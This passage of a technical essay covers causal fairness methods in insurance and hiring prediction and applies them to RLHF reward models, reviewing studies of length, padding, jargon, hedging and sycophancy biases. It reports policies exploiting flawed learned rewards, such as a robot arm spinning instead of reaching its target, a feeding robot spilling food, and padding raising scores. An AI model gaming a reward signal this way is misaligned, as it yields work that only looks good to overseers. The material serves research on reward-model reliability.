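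Averaging also changes the total. The averaged premiums cover 110.77 expected claims, while the policyholders made 112. To make up the difference, the insurer can add the same amount to every premium, scale them all up, or change the weights, which need not match the population. Counting women as 48.3% instead of 44.8% restores the total. The error is smaller for the music predictions, which have a mean of 0.499 after averaging, while half of the students pass.

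More basically, the insurer has to know A for the people in its training data, though not for new customers, and insurers often lack complete records of attributes such as ethnicity. The data must also include people from each group with each combination of features. Lindholm and colleagues imagine a model that uses education, where one category is a degree from a girls' college. No man has this degree, so the insurer has no expected claim for such a man to include in the average. It would have to drop the feature, assume a value, or give men no weight, which fails if there is also a boys' college.

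The averaged prediction also has a causal interpretation when A influences both the features and the label and there are no hidden common causes. It then equals the expected label after an intervention that sets the features to x. This holds in the degree example, where changing someone's degree would not change the reviewers' average score of 5. It does not hold in the music example, because aptitude is a hidden common cause of both test results. Changing a student's initial result would not affect the final one, yet the averaged predictions still differ by 0.81 between students who passed the initial test and those who failed.

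Lindholm and colleagues later found another limitation. In *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022), they give an example in which the averaged price satisfies none of the three most popular criteria for fairness between groups, a result they call puzzling. The music example behaves similarly:

- Averaged predictions are higher for men than for women overall.
- They are also higher for men among the students who go on to pass the final test, so separation fails.
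- A score of 0.093 corresponds to a 5% chance of passing for a man and a 13.6% chance for a woman, so sufficiency fails.

Averaging prevents a model from inferring A from the features, but it does not make the features or the errors equal between groups, which helps explain these failures.

*Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) describes an extension of the method by Araiza Iturria and colleagues that separates the influence of A along different causal paths, and *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) proposes a way to handle several protected variables together. Zhu (2024), in *Machine Assisted Statistical Discrimination*, studies a related decision rule that gives everyone with the same features the same score, as though they shared one blended identity. The decision-maker then accepts everyone above a threshold. Zhu shows that suitable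 rules can benefit a disadvantaged group and lead to a fair equilibrium over time. However, the threshold can enlarge a gap, as it does in the hiring test.

### How a path constraint moves an effect

Path constraints seem more precise than averaging because they target only the influences that people object to. Ashurst and colleagues discuss two approaches. Nabi and Shpitser (2018) constrain the training objective so that the effect along an unfair path is small. Chiappa (2019) corrects each prediction after training by estimating what it would have been if A had taken a different value along the unfair paths.

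Ashurst and colleagues warn that constraining an unfair path can shift that path's effect onto one that people consider fair. Suppose the model in the degree example receives both sex and degree as inputs, but its output must not change when only an applicant's sex changes. It can then use only the degree, so it matches the model that never received sex as an input. The constraint removes the direct effect but creates the effect of 0.72 through the degree.

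A looser constraint produces a stranger result. Suppose the direct effect has to be zero only on average, when one switches men to women and leaves their degrees unchanged. Minimizing squared error under this condition gives:

| | Maths | Statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 5.53 | 5.53 |
| Women | 5.88 | 4.12 |

The average direct effect is 0.8 × 0.35 − 0.2 × 1.41, which is zero apart from rounding. The model achieves this by raising the scores of the few women with maths degrees, who count heavily in the constraint because most men have maths degrees. Most women have statistics degrees and still get low scores, so men remain 1.06 points ahead on average.

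An audit might miss this problem. With men as the baseline group, the effect through the degree is zero because men get the same score for either degree. With women as the baseline, it is 1.06. The auditor would need to check both directions and the paths that nobody intended to constrain.

In the music example, a path constraint makes the model useless rather than moving the effect. If the model cannot use sex directly, it can only prevent the biased test from transmitting an effect by ignoring the test. It then predicts 0.5 for everyone, and the average squared error rises from 0.086 to 0.25.

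Correcting predictions after training can avoid both problems if the causal model is right. In the degree example, this means training with sex as an input and then scoring every applicant as a man along the direct path, so everyone would get 6. In the music example, it means estimating how each woman would have done on the initial test as a man. Women who passed would still have passed, and they would get 0.907. Of the women who failed, 9.5% would have passed as men, so their corrected prediction is 0.132. The average prediction is then 0.5 for both sexes.

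This correction requires more knowledge than the other remedies do. Someone has to decide which paths are unfair and know how the initial test treats men and women of equal aptitude, although nobody records aptitude. Ashurst and colleagues caution that even methods that learn the causal model without a constraint may carry some risk of shifting effects.

### Legal limits

In the US, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers private employers with at least fifteen workers, prohibits both disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact can arise when a neutral rule disproportionately excludes a group, regardless of the employer's intent. According to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026), disparate impact liability began with the Supreme Court's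 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, and Congress wrote it into law in 1991.

A model that uses sex when it scores applicants can give different scores to two people who differ only in sex, which looks like disparate treatment. Hiding sex avoids this but may produce a disparate impact through features such as the degree. Averaging uses sex only in training, so applicants with the same features get the same score. That may make it easier to defend, but Lindholm and colleagues do not claim that their definitions match any jurisdiction's law.

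The federal government now opposes disparate impact liability. In June 2026, the Department of Justice announced a legal opinion that guidelines from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had pressured employers to discriminate by race (*Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*). The opinion does not change the statute, and Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) explains that employers can still be liable for disparate impact. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* adds that private plaintiffs and many state agencies can still bring such claims, although the EEOC will not. In October 2026, Law360's *Employment Authority* reported that a disparate impact case was heading to the Supreme Court.

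In the EU, the main question is whether developers may process the sensitive data they need to detect and correct bias. The AI Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to process special categories of personal data, such as ethnic origin and health, for this purpose. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since July 2026, moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models.

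Developers may process the sensitive data only if doing so is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data, not pass them to others, and delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. These conditions suit averaging better than supplying A, since a model with A as an input needs the sensitive data for every new person it assesses. Sex is not one of the special categories, so Article 4a would matter more for versions of these examples that involve ethnicity or religion. Permission to process such data for bias correction does not imply permission to treat people differently on the basis of those data.

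## What the causal analysis predicts about reward models

A reward model is a supervised predictor, so the theorems about hiring and music tests apply to it too. Ashurst and colleagues do not discuss reward models, so the four predictions below are new applications of their results and related ones. The numbers are made up unless a source is named. Most of the examples concern response length, which is easy to measure and which a writer can increase without adding substance.

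### The reward model as a graph

The label Y is 1 if the annotator chooses the first response and 0 if they choose the second. The features are the text of the prompt and both responses. The prediction is Ŷ = σ(Δr), where Δr is the first response's score minus the second's. The utility is the negative of the cross-entropy loss.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar draw a similar graph, in which the text determines how much the annotator values each response, and these values determine the choice. They add a variable for the annotator's circumstances, such as expertise or aims, which also influences the choice but which the model usually does not receive. If annotators write their own prompts, this variable influences the prompts as well.

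The theorems also apply when A is something other than a social group. A can be which of the two responses is longer, to study length, or the type of annotator, to study disagreement.

Unlike the earlier predictors, reward models score each response separately, so their predictions for different pairs must be consistent with a single set of scores. A predictor without this restriction could give each pair its own probability. The difference matters when annotators disagree.

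### The average preference for length

The model can compute a response's length from its text, so length is effectively one of its features. Since cross-entropy is P-admissible, Corollary 14 rules out an incentive to add a gap. An optimal reward model should therefore favour longer responses, on average, exactly as much as the annotators do, at least on pairs like those in its training data.

For a Bradley-Terry model, one can show this directly. Suppose the score includes a term w × length, where training chooses the weight w. Let ΔL be the first response's length minus the second's. If w rises slightly, the loss on a pair changes in proportion to (σ(Δr) − Y) × ΔL. At the best w, these changes average out to zero:

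E[(σ(Δr) − Y) × ΔL] = 0

If every response is either long or short, only pairs with one of each affect the condition. Across these pairs, the average predicted probability that the long response is chosen must equal the fraction of the time annotators chose it. If they chose it 60% of the time, the average prediction is 60%. When lengths vary more, pairs with a larger difference in length get more weight.

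The derivation assumes only that no other w would give a lower loss, so annotators need not behave as the Bradley-Terry model says. The model also doesn't need a separate input for length. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* that developers typically produce the score by applying a single linear layer to the internal representation that a language model computes from the text. The condition then holds for every quantity that is a linear function of this representation, possibly including length.

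One can test the prediction by collecting new pairs from the same source as the training data and comparing the model's average predicted probability for the longer response with the share of annotators who choose it. If the model's average exceeds that share by more than sampling error, the model is not optimal or cannot represent length properly.

The test has to average probabilities rather than scores, because annotators can choose one kind of response more often even when its average score is lower. Suppose every short response scores 0, while 90% of long responses score 0.5 and the rest score −6. The long responses have a lower average score, −0.15, but annotators choose them in 56% of pairs of one long and one short response. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves a similar result, that responses that agree with the user need not have a higher average reward even if annotators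 prefer them in most pairs.

A reward model that passes the test could still overvalue length in answers about programming and undervalue it in poems, as long as the errors cancel out. It would also reproduce any preference for length that the annotators have.

### Choosing the highest-scoring response

Suppose annotators choose the longer of two otherwise equal responses 51% of the time. An optimal reward model scores the longer response log(0.51/0.49) = 0.04 points higher. A system that always returns the higher-scoring response therefore returns the longer one every time. The difference between how often the longer and the shorter response is chosen grows from 0.02 to 1, just as a threshold widens the gap in the hiring test.

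Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the same split of 51% to 49%. They point out that a policy trained only to maximise reward will always give the majority's answer. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model softens this effect. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the standard formula for the optimal policy:

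new probability of a response ∝ old probability × exp(β × score)

A larger β means a weaker penalty. If the starting model gives the long and short responses equally often, a lead of 0.04 points has these effects:

| β | Probability of the long response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 100 | 98% |
| No penalty | 100% |

Even at β = 1, the policy matches the annotators only because the starting model is equally likely to give either response. If that model gave the long response 10% of the time, the new policy would give it 10.4% of the time. Xiao and colleagues consider this a bias of the method because it occurs even with a perfect reward model. They propose replacing the penalty with a bonus for varied output, which in theory makes the probability of each response proportional to exp(score). In the example, the policy would then give the long response 51% of the time, much like the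 randomised decisions in the hiring test.

The jump from 51% to 100% depends on the responses differing only in length. Suppose instead that scores also vary for other reasons, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that length still adds 0.04. Annotators then choose the longer response in 50.7% of mixed pairs. Picking the higher-scoring response in a mixed pair selects the longer one 51.1% of the time, and picking the best of 100 responses, half of them long, selects a long one about 52.5% of the time. The preference still grows with the number of responses, but much less.

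Choosing the response with the top score can even reverse a preference. Suppose each pair contains one long and one short response, and the long one scores 0.1 points lower in 60% of pairs and 3 points higher in the other 40%. Annotators choose the long response in 67% of pairs, but selecting the higher score returns it in only 40%. An auditor should therefore use the model's scores to work out how selection will change the share of long responses, then check the responses the system returns. The analysis would be wrong if that share stayed at the average predicted probability after selection, even where the scores implied a change.

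Developers may also apply a threshold before training. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers reduce several annotators' votes on a pair to the majority choice, so a 51% preference enters the training data as a unanimous one. A reward model that reproduces these labels has an ITV of zero relative to them, although it greatly exaggerates the preference in the original votes.

### Credit for what the model cannot check

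Suppose annotators mark each response on its own, starting from 5 and adding 1 point if it is correct or subtracting 1 if it is wrong. They don't care about length. However, careful work tends to produce responses that are both longer and more often correct, so 80% of long responses are correct and only 20% of short ones. A reward model that cannot check correctness has only the length to go on. Under squared error, it predicts

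long: 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.6

short: 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4

These figures come from the degree example, with correctness in place of the applicant's sex and length in place of the degree. Padding a short, wrong response with repetition raises its predicted mark by 1.2 points, from 4.4 to 5.6, although the annotators still give it 4.

The model would still pass the test for length. Annotators give long responses 5.6 on average and short ones 4.4, and the predictions have the same gap, so ITV is zero. The problem appears only when somebody changes the length of a given response. If A is the decision to pad, it affects the prediction along padding → length → prediction, but no causal path leads from padding to the label. Length is a requisite feature because the path length ← careful work → correctness → label is open. By Theorem 17, the graph therefore allows a positive PSIE.

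The same happens with pairwise choices. Suppose annotators prefer a correct response to a wrong one 88% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of two points, and otherwise choose at random. In pairs of one long and one short response, the long one is the only correct response 64% of the time and the short one 4% of the time. Annotators therefore choose the long response in

0.64 × 88% + 0.32 × 50% + 0.04 × 12% = 73%

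of these pairs. The reward model learns a lead of about 0.99 points for length. If it compares a wrong response with a padded copy, it predicts that 73% of annotators will choose the copy, although in fact only half would.

In the degree example, most people would want to keep the hidden variable, sex, out of the decision. Here the hidden variable is correctness, which the model should reward, so averaging it out would be a mistake. The natural remedy is to help the model check correctness, but the check has to be very reliable. With a check that is right 90% of the time, the best prediction for a response that passes is 5.95 if it is long and 5.38 if it is short. Padding still gains 0.56 points, almost half of the original amount. With a check that is right 99% of the time, padding gains 0.07 points.

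Yang and colleagues use a similar graph, in which the text contains causal factors, which determine the true reward, and non-causal factors such as length. They require the reward to be statistically independent of the non-causal factors, and describe this as insensitivity to them. In the padding example, independence and insensitivity are different requirements. A model that scored responses only on correctness would give the same score with or without padding, but its scores would still correlate with length because long responses are more often correct. Making the scores independent of length would require penalising long responses or leaving correctness out of the score. The padding test is closer to what Yang and colleagues want.

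To estimate the PSIE, a padding test has to measure how lengthening responses without adding content changes both the reward model's predicted choices and the annotators' actual choices. If the annotators favour the padded versions as much as the model predicts, the model has only reproduced their preference. The explanation also implies that the gain from padding should shrink as correctness becomes easier for the model to check, and should become a loss if the model is retrained on data in which short responses are more often correct. If the retrained model still rewarded padding by the same amount, the preference would have to come from elsewhere, such as the language model it is based on.

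More data of the same kind may not solve the problem. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that separating the effects of two features requires examples of every combination. If every long response in the data were correct and every short one wrong, no one could tell from the choices whether the annotators cared about length or correctness. If the features are strongly but not perfectly correlated, the estimates depend on the few exceptions, so they need much larger samples to be reliable.

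### Annotators who want different things

The annotator's type can also be the missing variable. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine medical experts who ask about niche topics and like technical answers. Suppose experts write 80% of the niche questions and choose the technical answer 90% of the time, while laypeople choose it 20% of the time. A model that isn't given the annotator's type predicts a 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76% chance that anyone with a niche question will choose the technical answer. A layperson with a niche question will then usually get an answer suited to an expert, because the question is evidence of expertise.

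*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the reward model's inputs. This includes the annotator's identity, the instructions they were following and the day of the week. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds changes in the annotator's state, so even one person's choices can depend on hidden context.

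Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on such data ranks responses by their Borda count. A response's Borda count is its average share of the votes when people compare it with each available response. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of responses appears equally often, and a model that can give each response any score.

The reason is similar to the argument about length. At the optimum, training cannot reduce the loss by changing the score of any one response a. Ignoring regularisation, this requires

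Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ P(a beats c), summed over the other responses c

The right-hand side is the total share of votes that a wins, and the left-hand side increases with a's score. A response that wins a larger share therefore gets a higher score.

An example from the same paper has three responses. In it, 60% of people rank them a, b, c from best to worst, 30% rank them b, c, a, and 10% rank them c, b, a. Solving the equations above gives scores of 1.03 for a, 1.17 for b and 0 for c. The predictions compare with the actual choices as follows:

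| Comparison | People who choose the first | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| a or b | 60% | 46% |
| a or c | 60% | 74% |
| b or c | 90% | 76% |

Most people prefer response a to b, and most prefer a to c, but the reward model ranks b first. The Borda counts are 0.57 for a, 0.60 for b and 0.33 for c, counting each response as tied with itself. A policy that maximises the reward model's score would therefore always give b.

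Hidden types alone would not cause this reversal, because a predictor that could give each pair its own probability would still predict 60% for a over b. But the reward model has only three scores, and no three scores can reproduce all the percentages. If the model received each person's type, it could fit every group's ranking, but developers would still have to decide whose ranking the policy should follow.

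Whether ranking b first is a mistake is debatable. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours responses with broad appeal over those that many people love and many others dislike. One could call b a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last. Critics object that the rule rewards blandness. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example, a has an average value of 6, compared with 2.8 for b, because the people who prefer a like it so much.

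Strength of preference also matters in the other example, a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the reward model learns to favor responses with less of this information. If 20% of users gain 10 units of benefit from reading about the grant and the rest lose 1 unit, mentioning it gives an average benefit of 1.2 units, even though 80% of users would rather not see it.

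No other way of training on the same choices could reliably rank responses by their average value. Suppose half of the annotators value a response at 3 and the rest value it at −1, while everyone values the alternative at 0. The response's average value is 1. If the values were 1 and −3, the average would be −1, but the annotators would still split evenly, because their choices show which response each person prefers and not by how much. However, Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the reward model does rank responses by average value if the hidden context acts as independent random noise with the same distribution for every response and certain mild conditions hold.

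Better records might at least show how annotators differ. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), pairwise choices alone cannot identify the types of annotator, and rankings of three or more responses are needed. But Halpern and colleagues describe results in which two comparisons per annotator are enough, under further assumptions about how preferences are structured.

The Borda result implies that adding or removing other responses can change how a reward model ranks a and b. If developers removed c from the example, a would win 60% of the remaining comparisons and lead b by 0.41 points. With c included, b leads a by 0.15 points, even though annotators' preferences between a and b are the same. A second copy of c would increase b's advantage in Borda count from 0.03 to 0.10. An experimenter could test this by keeping the annotators fixed, varying the other responses, and checking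 whether the model's ranking changes with the Borda counts. If a flexible model with plenty of data kept the same ranking when the Borda order changed, the theorem would not describe how it learns.

This sensitivity matters in practice because language models often produce many paraphrases of one answer. The number of paraphrases in the training data can affect the scores, even though it is little evidence of what people want. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many near-copies, but someone has to decide which responses count as similar.

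The rule also gives annotators a reason to lie. If the 60% who prefer a claimed to like c more than b, b's Borda count would fall to 0.40 and a would come first.

### Finite data, restricted models and new responses

All four predictions concern optimal models, and real ones can depart from them in several ways. With finite data, a large network may fit almost every training label. The condition for length then holds automatically on the training pairs, because σ(Δr) − Y is close to zero for each of them, but this implies nothing about new pairs. To prevent such overfitting, developers often penalise large weights. Adding a penalty of λw²/2 for the weight on length changes the condition to

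E[(σ(Δr) − Y) × ΔL] = −λw

If w is positive, the model then understates the annotators' preference for length. An overstated preference would need another explanation.

Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a reward model linear in fixed features can rank a response above one that every annotator prefers to it. The same weights determine all the scores, so fitting the rest of the data can outweigh a unanimous choice. An unrestricted model would not make this error, because a response that everyone prefers to another also has the higher Borda count.

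Restrictions also make it less clear what counts as a "missing" variable. The text a model receives fully determines whether a mathematical answer is correct. An optimal predictor would work out the answer and give no credit for length, but a real model may be unable to do so, or may not have learned to yet. Correctness is then hidden from it almost as if it were absent from the text. This is only an analogy, because the theorem does not distinguish between having information and being able to use it. The theorem applies more directly to facts that the text does not settle, such as whether a cited document exists.

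Finally, the predictions hold only for responses like those in the training data, and training a policy changes the responses. Suppose half of the original responses in the padding example were long, so that half of all responses were correct. If the policy learns to pad every short response, all responses become long but still only half are correct. The annotators would give them 5 on average, while the reward model would give them 5.6. An auditor who tested the reward model only on the original responses would find no error in the average scores.

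## What controlled tests find in reward models

A reward model can favour long responses because its annotators did, or because it learned to treat length as a sign of something else. Accuracy on new pairs does not distinguish these cases. Some experimenters therefore generate the labels from a reward function they wrote, so they know exactly what the labels reward. Others change one feature of a response, keep the rest as similar as they can, and see how the model's score changes. To tell whether the model has a preference that didn't come from its annotators, they must also compare the model's preferences with the training labels or with people's choices, as in the padding test.

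### Labels from a known reward

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied simulated robots. In one task, a two-jointed arm has to move its tip to a target. The true reward depends only on the tip's distance from the target and how much force the joints use. Tien and colleagues recorded 324 movements and, for every pair, labelled the movement with the higher true reward as better, which gave 52,326 comparisons.

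The reward model trained on these labels picked the better movement in 96.6% of new pairs. But a policy trained to maximise its score reached the target only 10% of the time, compared with 82.7% for a policy trained on the true reward. The first policy made the arm fold up and spin. In the training data, faster rotation was correlated with slightly higher true reward, and the reward model had learned to score faster movement higher. It gave the spinning policy an average score of 45.0 and the successful one 3.4, so the fault lay in the reward model and not in the training of the policy.

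Joint angles and speeds are distractor features here because they don't affect the true reward. When Tien and colleagues removed them from the inputs, the policy improved greatly. The causal analysis does not predict that including them would cause a failure, because the other inputs fully determine the label and an optimal model could ignore the distractors. The trained model was close to optimal on movements like those in its training data, but that data did not include an arm spinning at full speed.

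In one comparison, a simulated annotator mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs. Test accuracy stayed high, but the resulting policies were much worse than with perfect labels. In another task, where a robot feeds a person with a spoon, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect labels on the training movements, but further from it on the movements that the policies produced.

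Hiding information from the reward model had the largest effect. The feeding policy succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward model's input included what happened to the food. Without that information, success fell to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food, so only the reward model needed that information. This supports the prediction that a reward model will reward a stand-in when its input leaves out what the annotators care about. The labels rewarded actual feeding, so the preference for merely moving the spoon to the mouth came from the reward model.

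In a third task, a robot had to scratch an itch on a person's arm. The reward model's inputs contained everything needed to work out whether the robot had succeeded, but the learned reward led to success only 1.3% of the time, against 97% for the true reward. Performance rose sharply once Tien and colleagues added an input that directly recorded a successful scratch. In practice, then, a model's failure to compute a fact can be as harmful as leaving that fact out of its inputs.

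### What people's choices can reveal

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out conditions under which recorded choices reveal how people would choose between other responses. Write L(x; y, y′) for the choice a person would make if shown prompt x with responses y and y′. The conditions are:

- consistency: the choice a person records is the L that belongs to the texts they saw;
- unconfoundedness: which texts a person sees is independent of what that person would choose for any given texts;
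- positivity: every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of appearing.

Together they imply

E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | prompt x, responses y and y′]

Unconfoundedness means that the average choice among people who happened to see these texts equals the average if everyone saw them. It fails, for example, when medical experts write most of the niche questions.

Positivity cannot hold for actual texts because there are too many of them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that a person's reward depends only on certain features of the text, such as its truthfulness and tone. They call this assumption latent sufficiency. Positivity then has to hold only for combinations of these features, and one can predict choices about a new text from choices about earlier texts with the same features. If annotators have different aims, unconfoundedness and positivity must hold within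 each group that shares an aim. These conditions are sufficient but not always necessary.

In one experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested what happens when some combinations are rare. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for following instructions. They set the reward to one quarter of the truthfulness rating plus three quarters of the instruction rating, and labelled the response with the higher reward as preferred. They trained each reward model on only the texts and labels of 15,000 pairs, chosen so that the differences in the two ratings had a particular correlation. The shifted test used only pairs in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

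| Correlation in training | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the same correlation | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy on shifted pairs | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

Only pairs in which the two features favor different responses can show the features' relative weights. If the differences between the responses' ratings on the two features follow a bivariate normal distribution with correlation ρ, the share of such pairs is 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π. This share falls from 50% at ρ = 0 to about 14% at ρ = 0.9. An ordinary test also contains few such pairs, so it hardly detects the problem.

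The correlation explains only part of the accuracy loss on shifted pairs. Accuracy was 4.8 points lower even at ρ = 0, probably because opposing features leave the two responses closer in total reward. The correlation roughly doubled this gap, to 9.8 points. A known formula produced the labels, so the error came from the models. The result supports the warning about correlated features, and the problem is realistic because the correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63.

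The other experiment concerns annotators with different aims. In the HH-RLHF dataset, some annotators judged responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and each group worked with its own kind of prompt. Siththaranjan and colleagues had added synthetic labels so that every pair of responses had one label for each aim. This let Kobalczyk and van der Schaar vary how often the type of prompt matched the annotator's aim in training.

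They compared three models, all of which received the annotator's aim. The basic model treats the aim as one more input. The multihead model computes a single representation of the text and has a separate output for each aim. The adversarial model adds a network that tries to guess the aim from the representation, and training adjusts the representation to make the guess fail. Their accuracies on mismatched cases, such as a harmlessness judgement on a prompt from the helpfulness set, were as follows:

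| Training examples in which prompt and aim match | Basic | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

When prompt and aim always matched in training, all three models scored just below 55% on mismatched cases, and the more elaborate designs did not help. The same models scored between 64% and 68% on matched cases, so a test drawn from the original data would not have exposed the failure. When even 10% of the training examples were mismatched, the adversarial model gained more than five points.

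The prediction about mixed annotators concerned a reward model that lacks the annotator's type. Here the models had it and still failed because the training data contained no mismatched cases, just as an insurer has no data for estimating the claims of men with a degree from a girls' college. The models introduced errors that were not in the labels. However, the labels for mismatched cases were synthetic, so the accuracies may not reflect how well the models would predict real annotators.

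### Length

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models for chatbots by altering responses in ways that should not change which answer is better. Like most experiments on such models, it did not start from a known reward. Three of the models came from the company Skywork, one came from the research institute AllenAI, and one was an older model based on the language model DeBERTa.

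The test for length used one correct and one incorrect solution to each of a set of school maths problems, chosen from many attempts by a small language model. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. The table gives the share of problems on which each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. The last column shows the effect of a correction discussed below.

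| Reward model | Correct solution concise | Correct solution long | Long, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, but usually scored the correct one higher when it was longer. The four newer models penalised length, so they often scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one. Fein and colleagues link this penalty to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long responses.

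That explanation fits the prediction that reward models will penalize padding instead of rewarding it when short responses are more often the better ones in training. But Fein and colleagues did not examine the training labels or ask people to judge the long solutions, so their results cannot separate a penalty in the labels from one the models added. Part of the penalty could also come from mistakes the small model made while rewriting.

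On RewardBench 2, a varied set of good and bad responses, the newer models' scores rose with length (correlations between 0.27 and 0.47). A reward model can therefore score longer responses higher on average even if padding a particular answer lowers its score. A developer who looked only at the average would try to correct the newer models in the wrong direction, by penalising length.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to showing what a reward model adds, because people judged the same altered responses as the model. The language model GPT-4o rewrote an answer to strengthen one feature, such as its length, and then rewrote the result to weaken that feature. The study compared the two rewrites, rather than a rewrite with the original, so that general side effects of rewriting would affect both sides. For each feature, three people judged each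 of 100 pairs.

The four reward models tested favoured the longer version in 60.1% of pairs on average, while the majority of annotators favoured it in only 33.7%. These models were older than the Skywork models Fein and colleagues tested, and the questions were general instead of maths problems, so the two results do not conflict.

The comparison does not directly test the prediction that a reward model's average probability matches the annotators', because it records only which response ranked higher. The human verdicts on single pairs are also noisy, and the reported agreement rate implies that only about one in six verdicts on length was unanimous. Still, a 26-point difference in the overall rate is hard to attribute to noise.

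### Lists, jargon and the training labels

All four of these reward models learned from the same 80,000 pairs, which Liu, Zeng and colleagues (*Skywork-Reward*, 2024) selected and filtered from open preference datasets. Bharadwaj and colleagues could therefore examine the labels themselves, using a sample of 2,500 pairs.

The labels already showed the models' preference for lists. When only one of two responses in the sample used a list or similar structure, it was the chosen one 65.5% of the time. The reward models favoured the more structured rewrite in 89.5% of pairs, about the same rate as people did. The rise from 65.5% to 89.5% resembles the effect of always picking the response with the higher score. However, the two figures are not cleanly comparable, because structured responses in the training data also differ from others in content, whereas the rewrites were meant to differ only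 in structure.

The models seem to have introduced a bias towards jargon. In the training sample, responses with jargon beat responses without it 54.4% of the time. When people compared rewrites that differed mainly in jargon, they favoured the version with more jargon in 20.9% of pairs, while the models favoured it in 47.5%. As in the padding example, this gap would be expected if knowledgeable answers tend to contain jargon and the models cannot judge the knowledge directly. But the people who judged the rewrites had not supplied the training labels, so a difference in taste between the two groups could explain part of the gap.

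This explanation fits length less well. The relation between length and people's choices was about the same in the training sample as in the judgements of the rewrites, so the labels do not obviously explain why the models favoured the longer version so often. The preference could come from the language models that developers used to build the reward models, or from unmeasured features that accompany length.

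Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the models further on new pairs. To make these, they took pairs in which neither response had the unwanted feature, added it to the rejected response and kept the label. After this training, the models disagreed with the human majority 32.5% of the time on average, down from 39.4%. The improvement was statistically clear only for jargon and vagueness (making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones).

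The new pairs supply combinations that the original data may lack, as latent positivity requires. However, the feature appears only in losing responses, so a reward model trained on these pairs learns to penalize the feature rather than ignore it. That could produce the same overcorrection that Fein and colleagues found for length.

### Hedging, agreement, answer order and style

Fein and colleagues tested for a bias against hedging by placing a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" before an answer. In their view, a good reward model should rank a plain correct answer first, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. Across four sets of questions, hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. On maths questions,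 Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged correct answer above a plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

The models also favoured plain answers over hedged ones when the answers were wrong. In maths, the four newer models scored the hedged version of a wrong answer above the plain version in at most 5.6% of cases. A reward model might have learned that confident wording accompanies correct answers, as in the prediction about stand-ins, or annotators may like confident answers. The results fit both explanations because Fein and colleagues compared the models with an ideal ranking, not with human choices.

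The test for sycophancy, or agreement with the user, used questions that a reward model answered correctly, meaning that it scored the right option highest. A wrong suggestion was then added to the user's message. The models switched to scoring the suggested answer higher in between 24% (Skywork-Qwen-8B) and 63% (DeBERTa) of cases. Because a user's opinion is some evidence about the answer, a model could reasonably change its ranking if the right option had led only narrowly, but not if the model was certain. These tests do not distinguish between the two situations or show whether annotators had rewarded the same deference.

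Bharadwaj and colleagues tested agreeable wording, which is distinct from factual deference, by rewriting answers to validate the user's opinion. People favoured the agreeable version about half the time and the reward models somewhat less often, so on this measure the reward models added no preference for flattery. Three general-purpose language models used as judges favoured the agreeable version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs.

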